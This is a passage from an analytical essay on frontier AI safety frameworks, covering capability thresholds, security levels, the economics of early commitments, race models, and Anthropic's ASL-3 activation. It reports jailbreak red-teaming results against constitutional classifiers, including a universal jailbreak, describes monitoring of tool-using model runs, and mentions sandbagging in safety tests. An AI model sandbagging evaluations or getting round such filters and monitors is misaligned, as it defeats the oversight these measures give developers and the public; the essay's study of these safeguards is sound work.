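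Some frameworks did not specify their tests in advance. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped doing so and instead required a case that the model was far enough from the threshold. It said that fixed tests might miss new risks, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also dropped a sixfold safety buffer from its testing method because the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise figure. In March 2025 it abandoned a commitment to define the evaluations for the next level by the time it developed models at the current one. Magic, a developer of coding models, promised only to develop detailed evaluations before it deployed a frontier model.

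These changes are defensible, since a test chosen too early may measure the wrong thing. But a fixed test and pass mark let outsiders see whether the developer moved the threshold after learning how its model performed. Without them, outsiders have to judge the quality of an argument that the developer writes afterwards.

The threshold may also be missing. Anthropic listed the ability to carry out advanced cyberattacks as one that might call for ASL-3 safeguards, but set no threshold for it and promised only to keep assessing the risk. OpenAI has a similar list of "Research Categories", which includes sandbagging, where a model performs differently in a safety test than it would in real use. A promise without a threshold is weaker than one without a finished safeguard, because no test result can trigger it. If a developer has promised to stop at a defined threshold, it is still bound to stop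 there even if nobody knows how to build the safeguard.

Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to replicate and adapt autonomously as a trigger for stronger safeguards. By October 2024 the company had concluded that this ability, at the level first considered, did not call for ASL-3, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint for more testing. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out the threats. If the argument for early commitment is right, developers should set provisional thresholds and revise them in this way, but a reader in 2023 could not have known which thresholds were provisional.

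Even a threshold with a number in it can depend on a guess. One of Anthropic's thresholds, AI R&D-5, concerned models that dramatically accelerate AI research, which it defined as two years' worth of progress in effective compute within one year. To find the normal rate, the company multiplied three annual growth factors: 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms, and 3 for improvements made after training. The calculation was

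4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35 per year, and 35² = 1,225,

which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. The factor of 3 was an informal estimate. If it had been 2, the normal rate would have been about 23.5 and the threshold about 550, less than half as high. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes a different measure, a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A fivefold acceleration sounds much harder to reach than Anthropic's twofold one, but the companies were measuring different things from different baselines, so the two numbers do not show which threshold a given model would cross first.

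OpenAI has since proposed a shared measure for deciding when developers must prove that their safeguards are adequate. According to *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek news site InfoCom, developers would have to do so whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit. OpenAI suggests basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other evaluations. A single number would be harder to reinterpret than a phrase like "significantly help". But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is difficult to compare across laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, which come from its internal code. The proposal leaves open how to enforce the limits.

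### Four designs compared

The word "level" means different things in different frameworks. Since October 2024, Anthropic's ASLs have been levels of safeguards; before that, the term also covered models. OpenAI's High and Critical are levels of capability, although the company also speaks of safeguards that meet a "High standard". Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels" describe what a model can do. G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, numbers its levels of mitigation, with one scale for deployment and another for security. A company said to have "reached" a level could therefore have either a more dangerous model or better safeguards.

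OpenAI reserves High for abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Critical is for abilities that create an unprecedented kind of threat. The safeguards required at High vary by subject. A model rated High in biology needs protection against misuse before release, as well as security controls. One rated High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. For a model rated High in self-improvement, the framework requires only the security controls.

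OpenAI is revising its Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. The High and Critical levels were still in use in November, when *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quoted OpenAI's classification of GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and self-improvement.

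Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and sets each level at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause harm in that way. Version 3.0 of its framework, which METR's comparison uses, has separate levels for misuse, machine learning research and misalignment, where the danger comes from the model's own aims. The first level for weapons covers models that could help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", so applying it largely means estimating harm.

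G42's thresholds cover biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. For example, a model would cross a biological threshold if it enabled someone with only introductory experience of biology to develop a weapon. G42 grades deployment and security safeguards separately, so it can require a higher level of one than of the other.

| Framework | Level promised | How precisely it specifies the safeguards | If they are not ready |
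|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (since replaced) | ASL-3 | Criteria that the company must argue it has met, with examples of measures | Equivalent interim measures, or else withdrawal or deletion of the model; no comparable training without ASL-3 security |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (since replaced) | ASL-4 | Security against state-level thieves; other details left to a future update | A promise to specify them before training or deploying such a model |
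| OpenAI, version 2 | Safeguards for High capability | Illustrative examples; the company selects and tests measures for each deployment | No deployment until they sufficiently minimise the risk |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Safeguards for Critical capability | Unspecified in April 2025 | Halt further development |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Mitigations for each critical capability level | Security by reference to RAND's scale; deployment safeguards argued case by case | Conditions for halting deployment and development |
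| G42 | Numbered deployment and security levels | Thresholds call for "strict, proactive measures", graded on two scales | Conditions for halting deployment and development |

Both Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks also let the company lower its safeguards in some circumstances if a rival proceeds without comparable ones.

Other companies' frameworks also leave a lot open. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The companies tended to promise to develop mitigations without specifying them, and most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as a pause. The study acknowledges that low scores are partly to be expected when a young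 field is measured against older ones. The scores also reflect what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, so the immaturity of the science cannot explain the whole shortfall.

### Security levels and the attackers they describe

Anthropic named RAND's work as guidance for protecting its weights. RAND's five security levels, which the first section introduced, correspond to five kinds of attacker:

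- SL1 should withstand amateurs.
- SL2 should withstand professionals who look for easy opportunities.
- SL3 should withstand cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4 should withstand the standard operations of leading cyber powers.
- SL5 should withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

RAND's level numbers resemble Anthropic's, and ASL-2 security, which should stop most opportunistic attackers, is close to SL2. But ASL-3 security is not the same as SL3. It covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded states that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Version 2.2 also excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access. RAND's SL3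 includes insider threats, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3. Anthropic reasoned that the threats behind ASL-3 did not warrant protection against those insiders. That may be right for that threshold, but readers who treat the two scales as interchangeable would still overestimate the protection.

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, so a developer that promised not to train a certain kind of model without SL5 would have been accepting a pause of unknown length. Anthropic came close to this position with its AI R&D-5 threshold. It required at least ASL-4 security for a model past that threshold and expected that stronger security might be necessary.

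The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since made the target more definite by giving companies written requirements to compare their plans with. It does not show that any company can meet those requirements, or that a system that met them would withstand attack by a determined state. RAND's judgement was about achieving the level, so only a working system could overturn it.

### Lists of controls and outcomes to argue for

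A framework can describe a safeguard by listing controls, such as encryption or a limit on who may copy the weights. It can also state an outcome, such as "thieves are unlikely to obtain the weights", and leave the developer to argue that its controls achieve this. Anthropic moved from listing controls towards stating outcomes in October 2024, when it replaced detailed safeguards for ASL-3 with overall standards and criteria for meeting them. It wanted to be able to change the controls as it learned more.

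An inspector can check whether a security control is in place without determining how dangerous the model is. For example, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included an expectation that roughly 5 to 10 percent of employees would work on security or closely related matters, which the company could confirm from its staff records. But a developer could meet such expectations and still be vulnerable, because those employees might be doing the wrong work and a thief needs only one route that the listed controls don't cover.

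An outcome standard addresses the danger directly but is harder to check. For ASL-3 deployment, Anthropic required tests showing that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to be able to consistently get seriously dangerous help from the model. It did not specify how many hours testers would spend, what access they would have or what result would count as a pass. Two honest reviewers could therefore disagree about whether the same test results met the standard.

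OpenAI breaks its outcome into smaller claims. To show that malicious users cannot cause severe harm with a model, it may argue that the model refuses dangerous requests even when users try to trick it, that monitors catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For each safeguard, OpenAI is supposed to choose how to measure its effectiveness and what level is enough. The framework does not set these choices in advance, and OpenAI states that its appendix of examples is not a checklist. Outsiders can examine the choices if OpenAI publishes them.

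OpenAI used the same approach to fill in what was missing from the Critical level for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, states that safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from using such a model to develop exploits for unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems. They must also quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. OpenAI released the model two days later, along with its *Safety overview* (2026). The required outcomes make the purpose of the safeguards clear, but words such as "robustly" still let the company decide what counts as meeting them.

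Developers could make outcomes easier to check by attaching numbers to both halves of an if-then commitment. Stelling and colleagues draw on an earlier proposal that pairs a measurable sign of risk with a measurable sign that the safeguards work. Northmere, the invented developer, might write that if its model raises novices' success on a weapons-planning test from 10 to 30 percent, its filters must stop 99 of every 100 expert attempts to obtain that help. Outsiders would then know before the test which result would trigger the safeguard and which would show that it was working. Northmere would still have to justify its figures, because stopping 99 of 100 attempts might be far from enough if one success could cause a catastrophe.

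Many safeguards mix controls and outcomes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring that covers all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations in which the company's stronger models use tools. If the monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An auditor with access to the logs could check whether staff followed this procedure, but finding out how many breaches the monitor misses would also require tests in which someone deliberately tries to evade it.

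OpenAI now wants to bring such evidence together in safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a risk is acceptable. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before external release. But *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities bring behaviour that is hard to predict. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice, so outsiders had no settled rule for deciding when a gap in the argument should stop a training run.

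## What committing early does to a developer's incentives

When a framework leaves so much to a developer's judgement, its effect depends on what the developer will want to do when it has to meet a safety level. By then the developer may have a finished model and waiting customers, but a safeguard that isn't ready. Economists studied this kind of promise long before anyone made one about AI.

### Promises that become tempting to break

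People can sometimes gain by limiting their own choices. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. A seller who knows the house is worth $20,000 to him can hold out for more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

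Economists call an arrangement like the bet a commitment device. The bet works only if the seller can see it and cannot pay the third party to cancel it. When Northmere, the invented AI developer, publishes a promise to protect its model weights, everyone can see the promise, but Northmere can cancel it without asking anyone. Schelling observed that companies benefit from what lawyers call the right to be sued, because a company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign contracts.

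Northmere's promise to protect the weights changes what it finally does only if Northmere would not have protected them otherwise, and if breaking the promise would be worse for Northmere than keeping it.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains why people often end up wanting to break their own promises. Suppose a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain, and announces that it will not build dams there. Once people have built houses, the best policy is to protect them. Builders foresee this, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams. This problem is called time inconsistency, because the best plan to announce is no longer the best plan to follow when the time comes. It can happen even if officials weigh all the future consequences correctly, because they have no reason to count the effect that their decision has already had on the people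 who predicted it.

Northmere has the same problem. Its best plan today may be to announce that it will hold back any stronger model until its security reaches SL3, since this attracts careful staff and customers. By the time the model is ready, Northmere will already have them, and holding back would only lose money. Anyone who foresees this will discount the promise from the start. Economists usually conclude, as in the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, that binding rules make announcements believable.

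That lesson applies less well to AI. Kydland and Prescott's argument holds even for a government that knows exactly what its policies will do. Northmere will learn a lot about the danger and the safeguards between making its promise and having to keep it. It might change its plan because it was tempted or because it learned something, and the published revision could look the same either way.

### What outsiders can learn from a promise

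*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI (2025)* defines a credible commitment as one that others believe the promiser will carry out. Outsiders have more reason to believe a promise if a careless company would not have made it.

Outsiders can use a promise to reach SL3 to tell careful companies from careless ones only if breaking it costs more than a careless company can gain by making it falsely. Suppose the promise earns a company $40 million in extra business. Keeping it costs a careful company $20 million, because it has already done much of the work, and costs a careless one $80 million. If breaking the promise costs $30 million in lost reputation, the careless company gains $10 million by making it and then breaking it. Both companies promise, so outsiders cannot tell them apart. If breaking the promise costs $50 million, the careless company loses money whether or not it keeps its word,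 so it does better not to promise. The careful company still gains $20 million by promising.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Two of the difficulties it describes also apply, by analogy, to companies. One is that the gains from breaking a promise may grow. A reputation worth $50 million is a lot to risk for a model worth $40 million, but not for one worth $4 billion. The other is that the promiser may change. Northmere's directors may be sincere today, but different people may run the company when the level falls due.

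A developer could try to prove its sincerity by spending money in advance, for example on a large security team. Patell and Guest doubt that spending which only conveys information will work when the eventual prize is very large, because an aggressive actor may be willing to spend the money and wait. The security team would still help protect the weights.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics (2023)* questions whether outsiders should concentrate on promises, because everyone wants the benefits of making a commitment without having to follow through. Outsiders could instead judge a company by its ordinary conduct, such as whether it allows audits. They can consider both promises and conduct, and a company's record is also evidence of whether it will keep its next promise.

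### Four courses when a level falls due

A small model shows why a heavy penalty may fail to make a developer keep its promise. The model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose Northmere has a new model ready, and the promised level now falls due. It can take one of four courses:

- It can meet the level, at cost C. This includes the cost of holding the model back if the safeguard is late.
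- It can revise the promise, at cost V, which covers criticism and lost trust.
- It can declare that the model has not crossed the threshold, at cost M.
- It can breach the promise openly or secretly. If the chance of detection is d and the penalty is P, the expected cost is d × P.

Northmere picks the cheapest option, so it pays min{C, V, M, d × P}. In the table, costs are in millions of dollars and the chance of detection is one half.

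| Situation | Meet (C) | Revise (V) | Declare not crossed (M) | Breach (d × P) | Northmere's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 80 | 100 | 30 | 20 | 40 | Declare not crossed |
| Penalty of 800 | 100 | 30 | 20 | 400 | Declare not crossed |
| Penalty of 800; outsiders decide whether the model has crossed the threshold | 100 | 30 | 150 | 400 | Revise |
| Penalty of 800; outsiders must also approve revisions | 100 | 150 | 150 | 400 | Meet |
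| Penalty of 80; outsiders control both decisions | 100 | 150 | 150 | 40 | Breach |

Multiplying the penalty by ten doesn't change the outcome in the second row, because Northmere was never going to breach the promise when it had a cheaper option. The penalty matters only once revision and reclassification both cost more than meeting the level. It must then be at least C ÷ d, or $200 million, to deter a breach. If the chance of detection were one in ten, the penalty would have to be $1 billion.

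Detection may well be that unlikely for weight security. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House? (2025)* scored 16 companies on their 2023 commitments, using only their public disclosures. Eleven scored zero on protecting model weights. Some may have had good security and kept the details private, but an outsider could not tell them apart from companies that had done nothing.

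A company that declares a threshold uncrossed is often being honest, because most models really are below it, but it can say the same thing when the answer is unclear. Schelling noted that a negotiator who wants to give way needs an excuse, preferably a reinterpretation of the original commitment. Such excuses are harder to find under a rule like Anthropic's, which counted a model as over the threshold unless the company could show otherwise. Some companies have accepted this burden in practice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further tests would show a threshold had been crossed.

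Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, reach a related result with a fuller model. An AI vendor chooses how open to be to auditing and how much to spend on reducing harm, and its customer then decides how closely to monitor it. The vendor meets the visible requirement and does no more. In their worked example, the chance of harm is 60 percent if the vendor does nothing to reduce it. When customers find it hard to switch vendors and there is no independent audit, the vendor reduces the chance only to 37 percent. Easier switching lowers it to 27 percent, and adding strong independent audit rights lowers it to zero.

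Their vendor cannot rewrite the requirement or exempt itself, so penalties work better on it than on Northmere. They also consider making the vendor pay when harm occurs, even if no one can prove it broke a rule. This liability would help with Northmere too, since revising a promise would not reduce what it owed after a disaster. But it would deter Northmere less if the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

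### When the level may be impossible to reach

We have assumed so far that Northmere could always build the safeguard if it spent enough. That may be false for the highest security levels and for safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour.

Suppose an honest company would build the safeguard if it could, even without promising to, and gains $30 million in trust by promising. If the safeguard proves impossible, the company has to hold back its model at a cost of $400 million, because it won't break the promise or make a false declaration, and it regards revising the promise as breaking it. The company should promise only if the chance of impossibility is below 30 ÷ 400, or 7.5 percent. If it could revise the promise openly at a cost of $100 million, it could promise without expecting a loss at any chance up to 30 percent. A dishonest company that expects to falsely declare the threshold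 uncrossed, at a cost of $20 million, will promise however unlikely success is, because that cost is less than the $30 million it gains.

Strict promises can deter the companies that would have taken them seriously. Making every revision easy would bring those companies back, but it would also let others abandon their promises. It would be better to make revision easy only when independent experts agree that the safety level can't be reached, and hard when the company merely finds it inconvenient.

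Schelling suggests another remedy, dividing a large promise into small ones. Two people who each promise $1 million to the Red Cross if the other gives the same may both be afraid to go first. If they give a little at a time, neither risks more than one small payment. Northmere could similarly promise a design by March, a working prototype by September and an attack exercise by the following spring. Each step would be easier to check, and an early failure would warn everyone that the final level was in doubt. The steps would help less if all the difficulty lay in the last one.

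The chance that a commitment will prove impossible to keep is hard to estimate because nobody knows how productive safety research will be. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines a developer that has to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling while delaying its models by no more than a year. In this scenario, the most advanced model would carry about 57 times the permitted risk without protection, so safety research has to halve the risk nearly six times. With all the developer's computing power devoted to safety, one halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes at least 17.2 months. The developer has 30 months, made up of the 18 that development takes at full speed and the permitted year of delay. If research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes (17.2 ÷ 30), no plan can keep both promises.

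Even that much productivity may not be enough, because the company also needs computing power to develop its models. Gan finds a workable plan that needs up to 21 percent more productivity. The company first devotes everything to safety, then repeats its normal development path with the larger computing supply it has by then. At the lowest productivity for which one version of this plan works, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. So a company could keep both promises and still run a risk that many people would find intolerable. The scenario shows that a company promising a safety level by a set date is also relying on research to move fast enough. It rests on a forecasting group's judgements, because nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes.

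### What an early promise changes

A company consists of teams with different priorities, although the four-option model treats Northmere as a single decision-maker. Suppose strong security requires both the security team and the team that runs the computing clusters to give up other work, and neither team's contribution is useful without the other's. Each team will hold back if it expects the other to. A public target with a date gives each team a reason to expect the other to cooperate, which makes the level easier to reach. This would work even if no outsider could punish Northmere for missing the date, so it is probably the best reason to promise early.

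A shared target can also lead every team to work on the wrong thing. Northmere might spend two years protecting its weights, then discover that customers can do the same harm through its ordinary product. Schelling pointed out that people often cannot observe what they care about, so they base agreements on something they can observe, as when a firm pays its sales staff for sales instead of effort. A developer that has promised a particular measure has a reason to deliver it even after learning that it achieves little. Promising an outcome instead would let Northmere switch to a better safeguard, but unless someone else judged the substitute, switching would become another easy way to avoid the commitment.

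Early promises matter more when safeguards take a long time to build. If a safeguard takes 24 months and the dangerous model is 18 months away, a company that starts now will be unprotected for 6 months, compared with 24 if it waits for the model. Northmere could start now without promising anything, but time inconsistency affects the work every quarter, because a three-month delay always seems minor next to a product launch. Eight such delays add up to two years, and a public schedule makes each one visible.

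Promises can also give legislators a floor for regulation, because a company that has promised a safety level can hardly argue that no reasonable developer could accept it. Companies can foresee this and may promise only what they already do, which would set the floor too low. Legislators could partly correct for this by looking at the most demanding promise any company has kept, not only at what all of them offer.

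Employees, journalists and customers can cite a published level when a company falls short of it, which makes it harder for the company to revise the level quietly. *Media and responsible AI governance (2025)* includes such commentators in a formal framework alongside users, developers and regulators, and notes that they can also watch the regulators. But a published target can do harm if people think it has already been met. A government that believes Northmere's weights are already safe may postpone its own rules, and the public could end up worse off than if Northmere had promised nothing. Northmere could prevent most of this confusion by publishing its achieved level next to its target, without revealing its specific weaknesses to thieves.

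A company that expects to need a way out can also write one into the promise. Stelling and colleagues quote xAI's framework, under which the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". Meta commits more clearly to stopping development, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat, so a dangerous model might not count if existing tools offered similar help. In the four-option model, such wording lowers M, years before the level falls due. Schelling warned that when limits are not carefully defined, both sides may prefer to find that nobody has crossed them. A regulator who wants to avoid a fight and a company that wants to release its model could easily agree that the risk was justifiable.

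Some vagueness is honest, since nobody can write a precise test for an ability that researchers barely understand. A developer can show that it is not just keeping its options open by giving a date for replacing the vague term and explaining what it still needs to learn. Readers can also give less weight to a vague promise if they read the wording and not just the headline.

### Pledges in models of an AI race

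Companies that make no safety commitments may gain an advantage over those that do. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, using evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread because others copy them. In their model, two developers race through about 100 rounds of work towards a large prize. In each round, a developer either pays for safety precautions or skips them and moves 1.5 times as fast. A developer that skips them may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains.

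Let s be the speed of an unsafe developer and p its chance of disaster. If we ignore the small costs and benefits of each round, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones when s(1 − p) > 1, or p < 1 − 1/s. For s = 1.5, the risk must be below 33 percent.

Unsafe behaviour can spread at much higher risks, because an unsafe developer beats a safe one to the whole prize. In a large population, a strategy tends to spread if it earns more in total from meeting one opponent of each type. Measured in prizes per 100 rounds, a safe developer earns 1/2 against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns s(1 − p) against a safe one and half that against another unsafe one. Unsafe behaviour therefore spreads when

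s(1 − p) × 3/2 > 1/2, or p < 1 − 1/(3s),

which is about 78 percent for s = 1.5. Between 33 and 78 percent, developers would be better off if they were all safe, but they copy the unsafe ones.

Han and colleagues then let the developers agree in advance to be safe. The agreement holds only if both join, and there are five strategies:

- Some developers join, keep their word and punish a partner who breaks the agreement.
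- Some join and keep their word, but leave the punishing to others.
- Some join falsely and behave unsafely.
- Some refuse to join and behave unsafely.
- Some refuse to join but behave safely anyway.

Punishment slows both the cheat and the punisher. At low risk, developers who openly refused to pledge and took risks came to dominate. At moderate risk, those who kept their pledge and punished cheats dominated, and at high risk most developers were safe without any agreement. Punishing all unsafe behaviour, with no option to pledge, worked less well. When punishment slowed its target a lot and the punisher only a little, it suppressed risk-taking that would have benefited the developers, and when it was weak, a lot of harmful risk-taking survived. The results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing.

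Refusing to pledge gives no advantage here because developers who punish cheats develop safely only when the other developer has also pledged. If the other developer refuses, the punishers race unsafely too. This protects them from losing the race but exposes the public to two unsafe developers.

The model also makes promises easier to enforce than they are in reality. In the model, developers always know which action is safe, can always take it, and can see when a partner has cheated. Nobody can revise a pledge or argue that it does not yet apply. The model measures collective benefit only by the developers' gains and losses, so risk-taking that looks beneficial in the model might not be if a disaster also harmed other people. The results support voluntary pledges with clear terms and reliable sanctions, the features that AI developers' promises most often lack.

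There is some evidence that people respond to their rivals as the model assumes. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 participants play a similar race in pairs. Unsafe choices moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1, but raised the player's chance of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The researchers had expected less unsafe play at 90 percent than at 60, but found no significant difference. In an unplanned analysis, they found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so and when they had fallen behind. The players were not executives and could not make pledges. Still, the results suggest that threatening a developer with larger losses may discourage unsafe choices less than showing it that its rivals are being careful.

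Companies might even hold back without promises. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that share the risk of a disaster that would end both their profits. The risk appears when the more advanced firm gets ahead of the current state of safety research. Suppose profits would grow by 20 percent a year if both firms raced, and by 10 percent if both kept pace with safety research. The firms would then do better by both keeping pace if racing carried a yearly risk of disaster above 10 percent, the difference between the two growth rates. Each firm must also have no reason to race ahead alone, which doesn't follow from the first condition.

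Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, pacing is stable but racing together is not. In between, both are stable, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. An early promise could matter most in this middle range by giving both firms a reason to expect restraint. But restraint becomes harder to sustain if firms can conceal new capabilities until deployment, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. A promise to disclose what internal models can do may therefore slow a race more than a promise about safeguards that rivals cannot inspect.

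## Three AI safety levels promised before they could be met

The theory in the previous section predicts that when a developer has to meet a safety level it promised, it will be tempted to revise the promise or declare that its model has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI have both faced that situation with real models. Anthropic promised its ASL-3 safeguards in 2023 and activated them in 2025, but it withdrew a promise to define ASL-4 in advance. OpenAI promised in 2023 to restrict any model that reached its Critical level for cybersecurity, and it gave GPT-6 Astra that rating in September 2026.

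### The work that followed the ASL-3 promise

Anthropic set out ASL-3 in some detail in September 2023, when its models needed only ASL-2. In 2026, Anthropic recalled that language models had been "essentially chat interfaces" at the time. The company could not have shown that it met ASL-3, because it had not yet built the filters it later relied on to protect against misuse.

Those filters target jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Anthropic's researchers trained separate models, called constitutional classifiers, to read users' requests and the main model's answers and block those that would help someone make a weapon. They generated the training examples from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, so they could produce new examples whenever the list changed.

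In test results Anthropic published in early 2025, a model without the classifiers gave forbidden help on 86 percent of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, and a model with them did so on 4.4 percent. The classifiers added about 24 percent to the cost of running the model and made it refuse an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests. Earlier, 183 people had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a previous version without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of forbidden questions, but that version refused too many harmless questions. Anthropic then invited the public to attack the newer version for a week. Four people got past all eight stages of the test, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

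Even with filters that failed only 4.4 percent of the time, a user would have a better than even chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, if the attempts were independent. Making a weapon takes many answers, though. A user who needed ten, and had to find a new jailbreak for each, would make about 230 attempts on average (10 ÷ 0.044), and each attempt would give Anthropic a chance to notice and close the account. With a universal jailbreak, the user would need to succeed only once. The public test therefore showed that the filters could not be the only defence, and Anthropic also paid people to report new jailbreaks.

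Training the classifiers was only part of the job. Karnofsky, who was advising Anthropic on its policy at the time, says the work fell to many departments with different managers and priorities. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's production systems and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to answer customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked and decide who deserved an exemption. Partner companies that sold access to Anthropic's models had to run the same classifiers. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the people involved, and everyone knew the company had publicly declared the goal.

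Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models would not have become this resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the company's policy, although he is unsure whether the goal deserved so much effort. His account supports the argument that a public target helps teams cooperate. But nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without the promise. Some other companies later adopted similar filters for biological weapons content. Anthropic counts this among its policy's successes, though developers might have built such filters anyway once their models became capable enough.

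For the security half of ASL-3, Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, especially egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Weights are very large files, so a low limit gives defenders time to react. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, copying them out takes less than three hours at 100 megabytes a second, but more than eleven days at 1 megabyte a second. The limit helps even after a thief has broken through other defences, as long as someone notices the theft in time.

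Karnofsky considers these controls a fairly good bet, but he worries that the emphasis on weights drew attention away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected the company against more kinds of attack. A promise can get a team to work hard on a measure that may not be the best use of their time.

### Activation as a precaution

Anthropic had to meet its ASL-3 commitments in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company's tests suggested the model might help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that someone might be able to use the model to synthesise something like COVID.

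Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a "precautionary and provisional" step because it could no longer show that the model was safely below the threshold. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, and it could return to ASL-2 if later evidence allowed.

In the previous section's four-option model, the easiest course in an unclear case was often to declare that the threshold hadn't been crossed. Anthropic did the opposite. It helped that its policy put the burden of proof on the company, but also that the safeguards were ready. Anthropic later wrote that it could introduce them on its own and at reasonable cost. We can't tell from this case how the company would have judged the same evidence if the filters had been a year late.

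Nine months later, Anthropic still could not make a convincing case that the risk was either low or high. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, but this did not prove that a novice could succeed in a laboratory. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that developers have more powerful models by the time a trial ends.

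In a Safeguards Report for its board and the public, Anthropic explained why it believed it met ASL-3. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, found that the company had to collect information from many departments to write it, and that doing so showed where the defences were weakest. When someone later proposed a new exemption from the filters, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. Having to justify its claim to meet ASL-3 therefore had some influence on the company's decisions after ASL-3 was activated, although the company was still assessing itself.

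### The exclusion of sophisticated insiders

On May 14, about a week before the activation, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to claim. The previous text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all "sophisticated insiders" with access to systems that process the weights, because Anthropic thought the threats behind ASL-3 did not warrant protection against such insiders.

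According to Karnofsky, staff had disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required the company to stop even a skilled engineer with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it did not cover such insiders, and he thinks the company probably met that lower bar even without the bandwidth controls.

Critics thought Anthropic was weakening its security requirements just before it had to meet them. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had not explained which systems counted or what fraction of its employees had access to them. He argued that if the fraction was high, the change could greatly reduce the security required.

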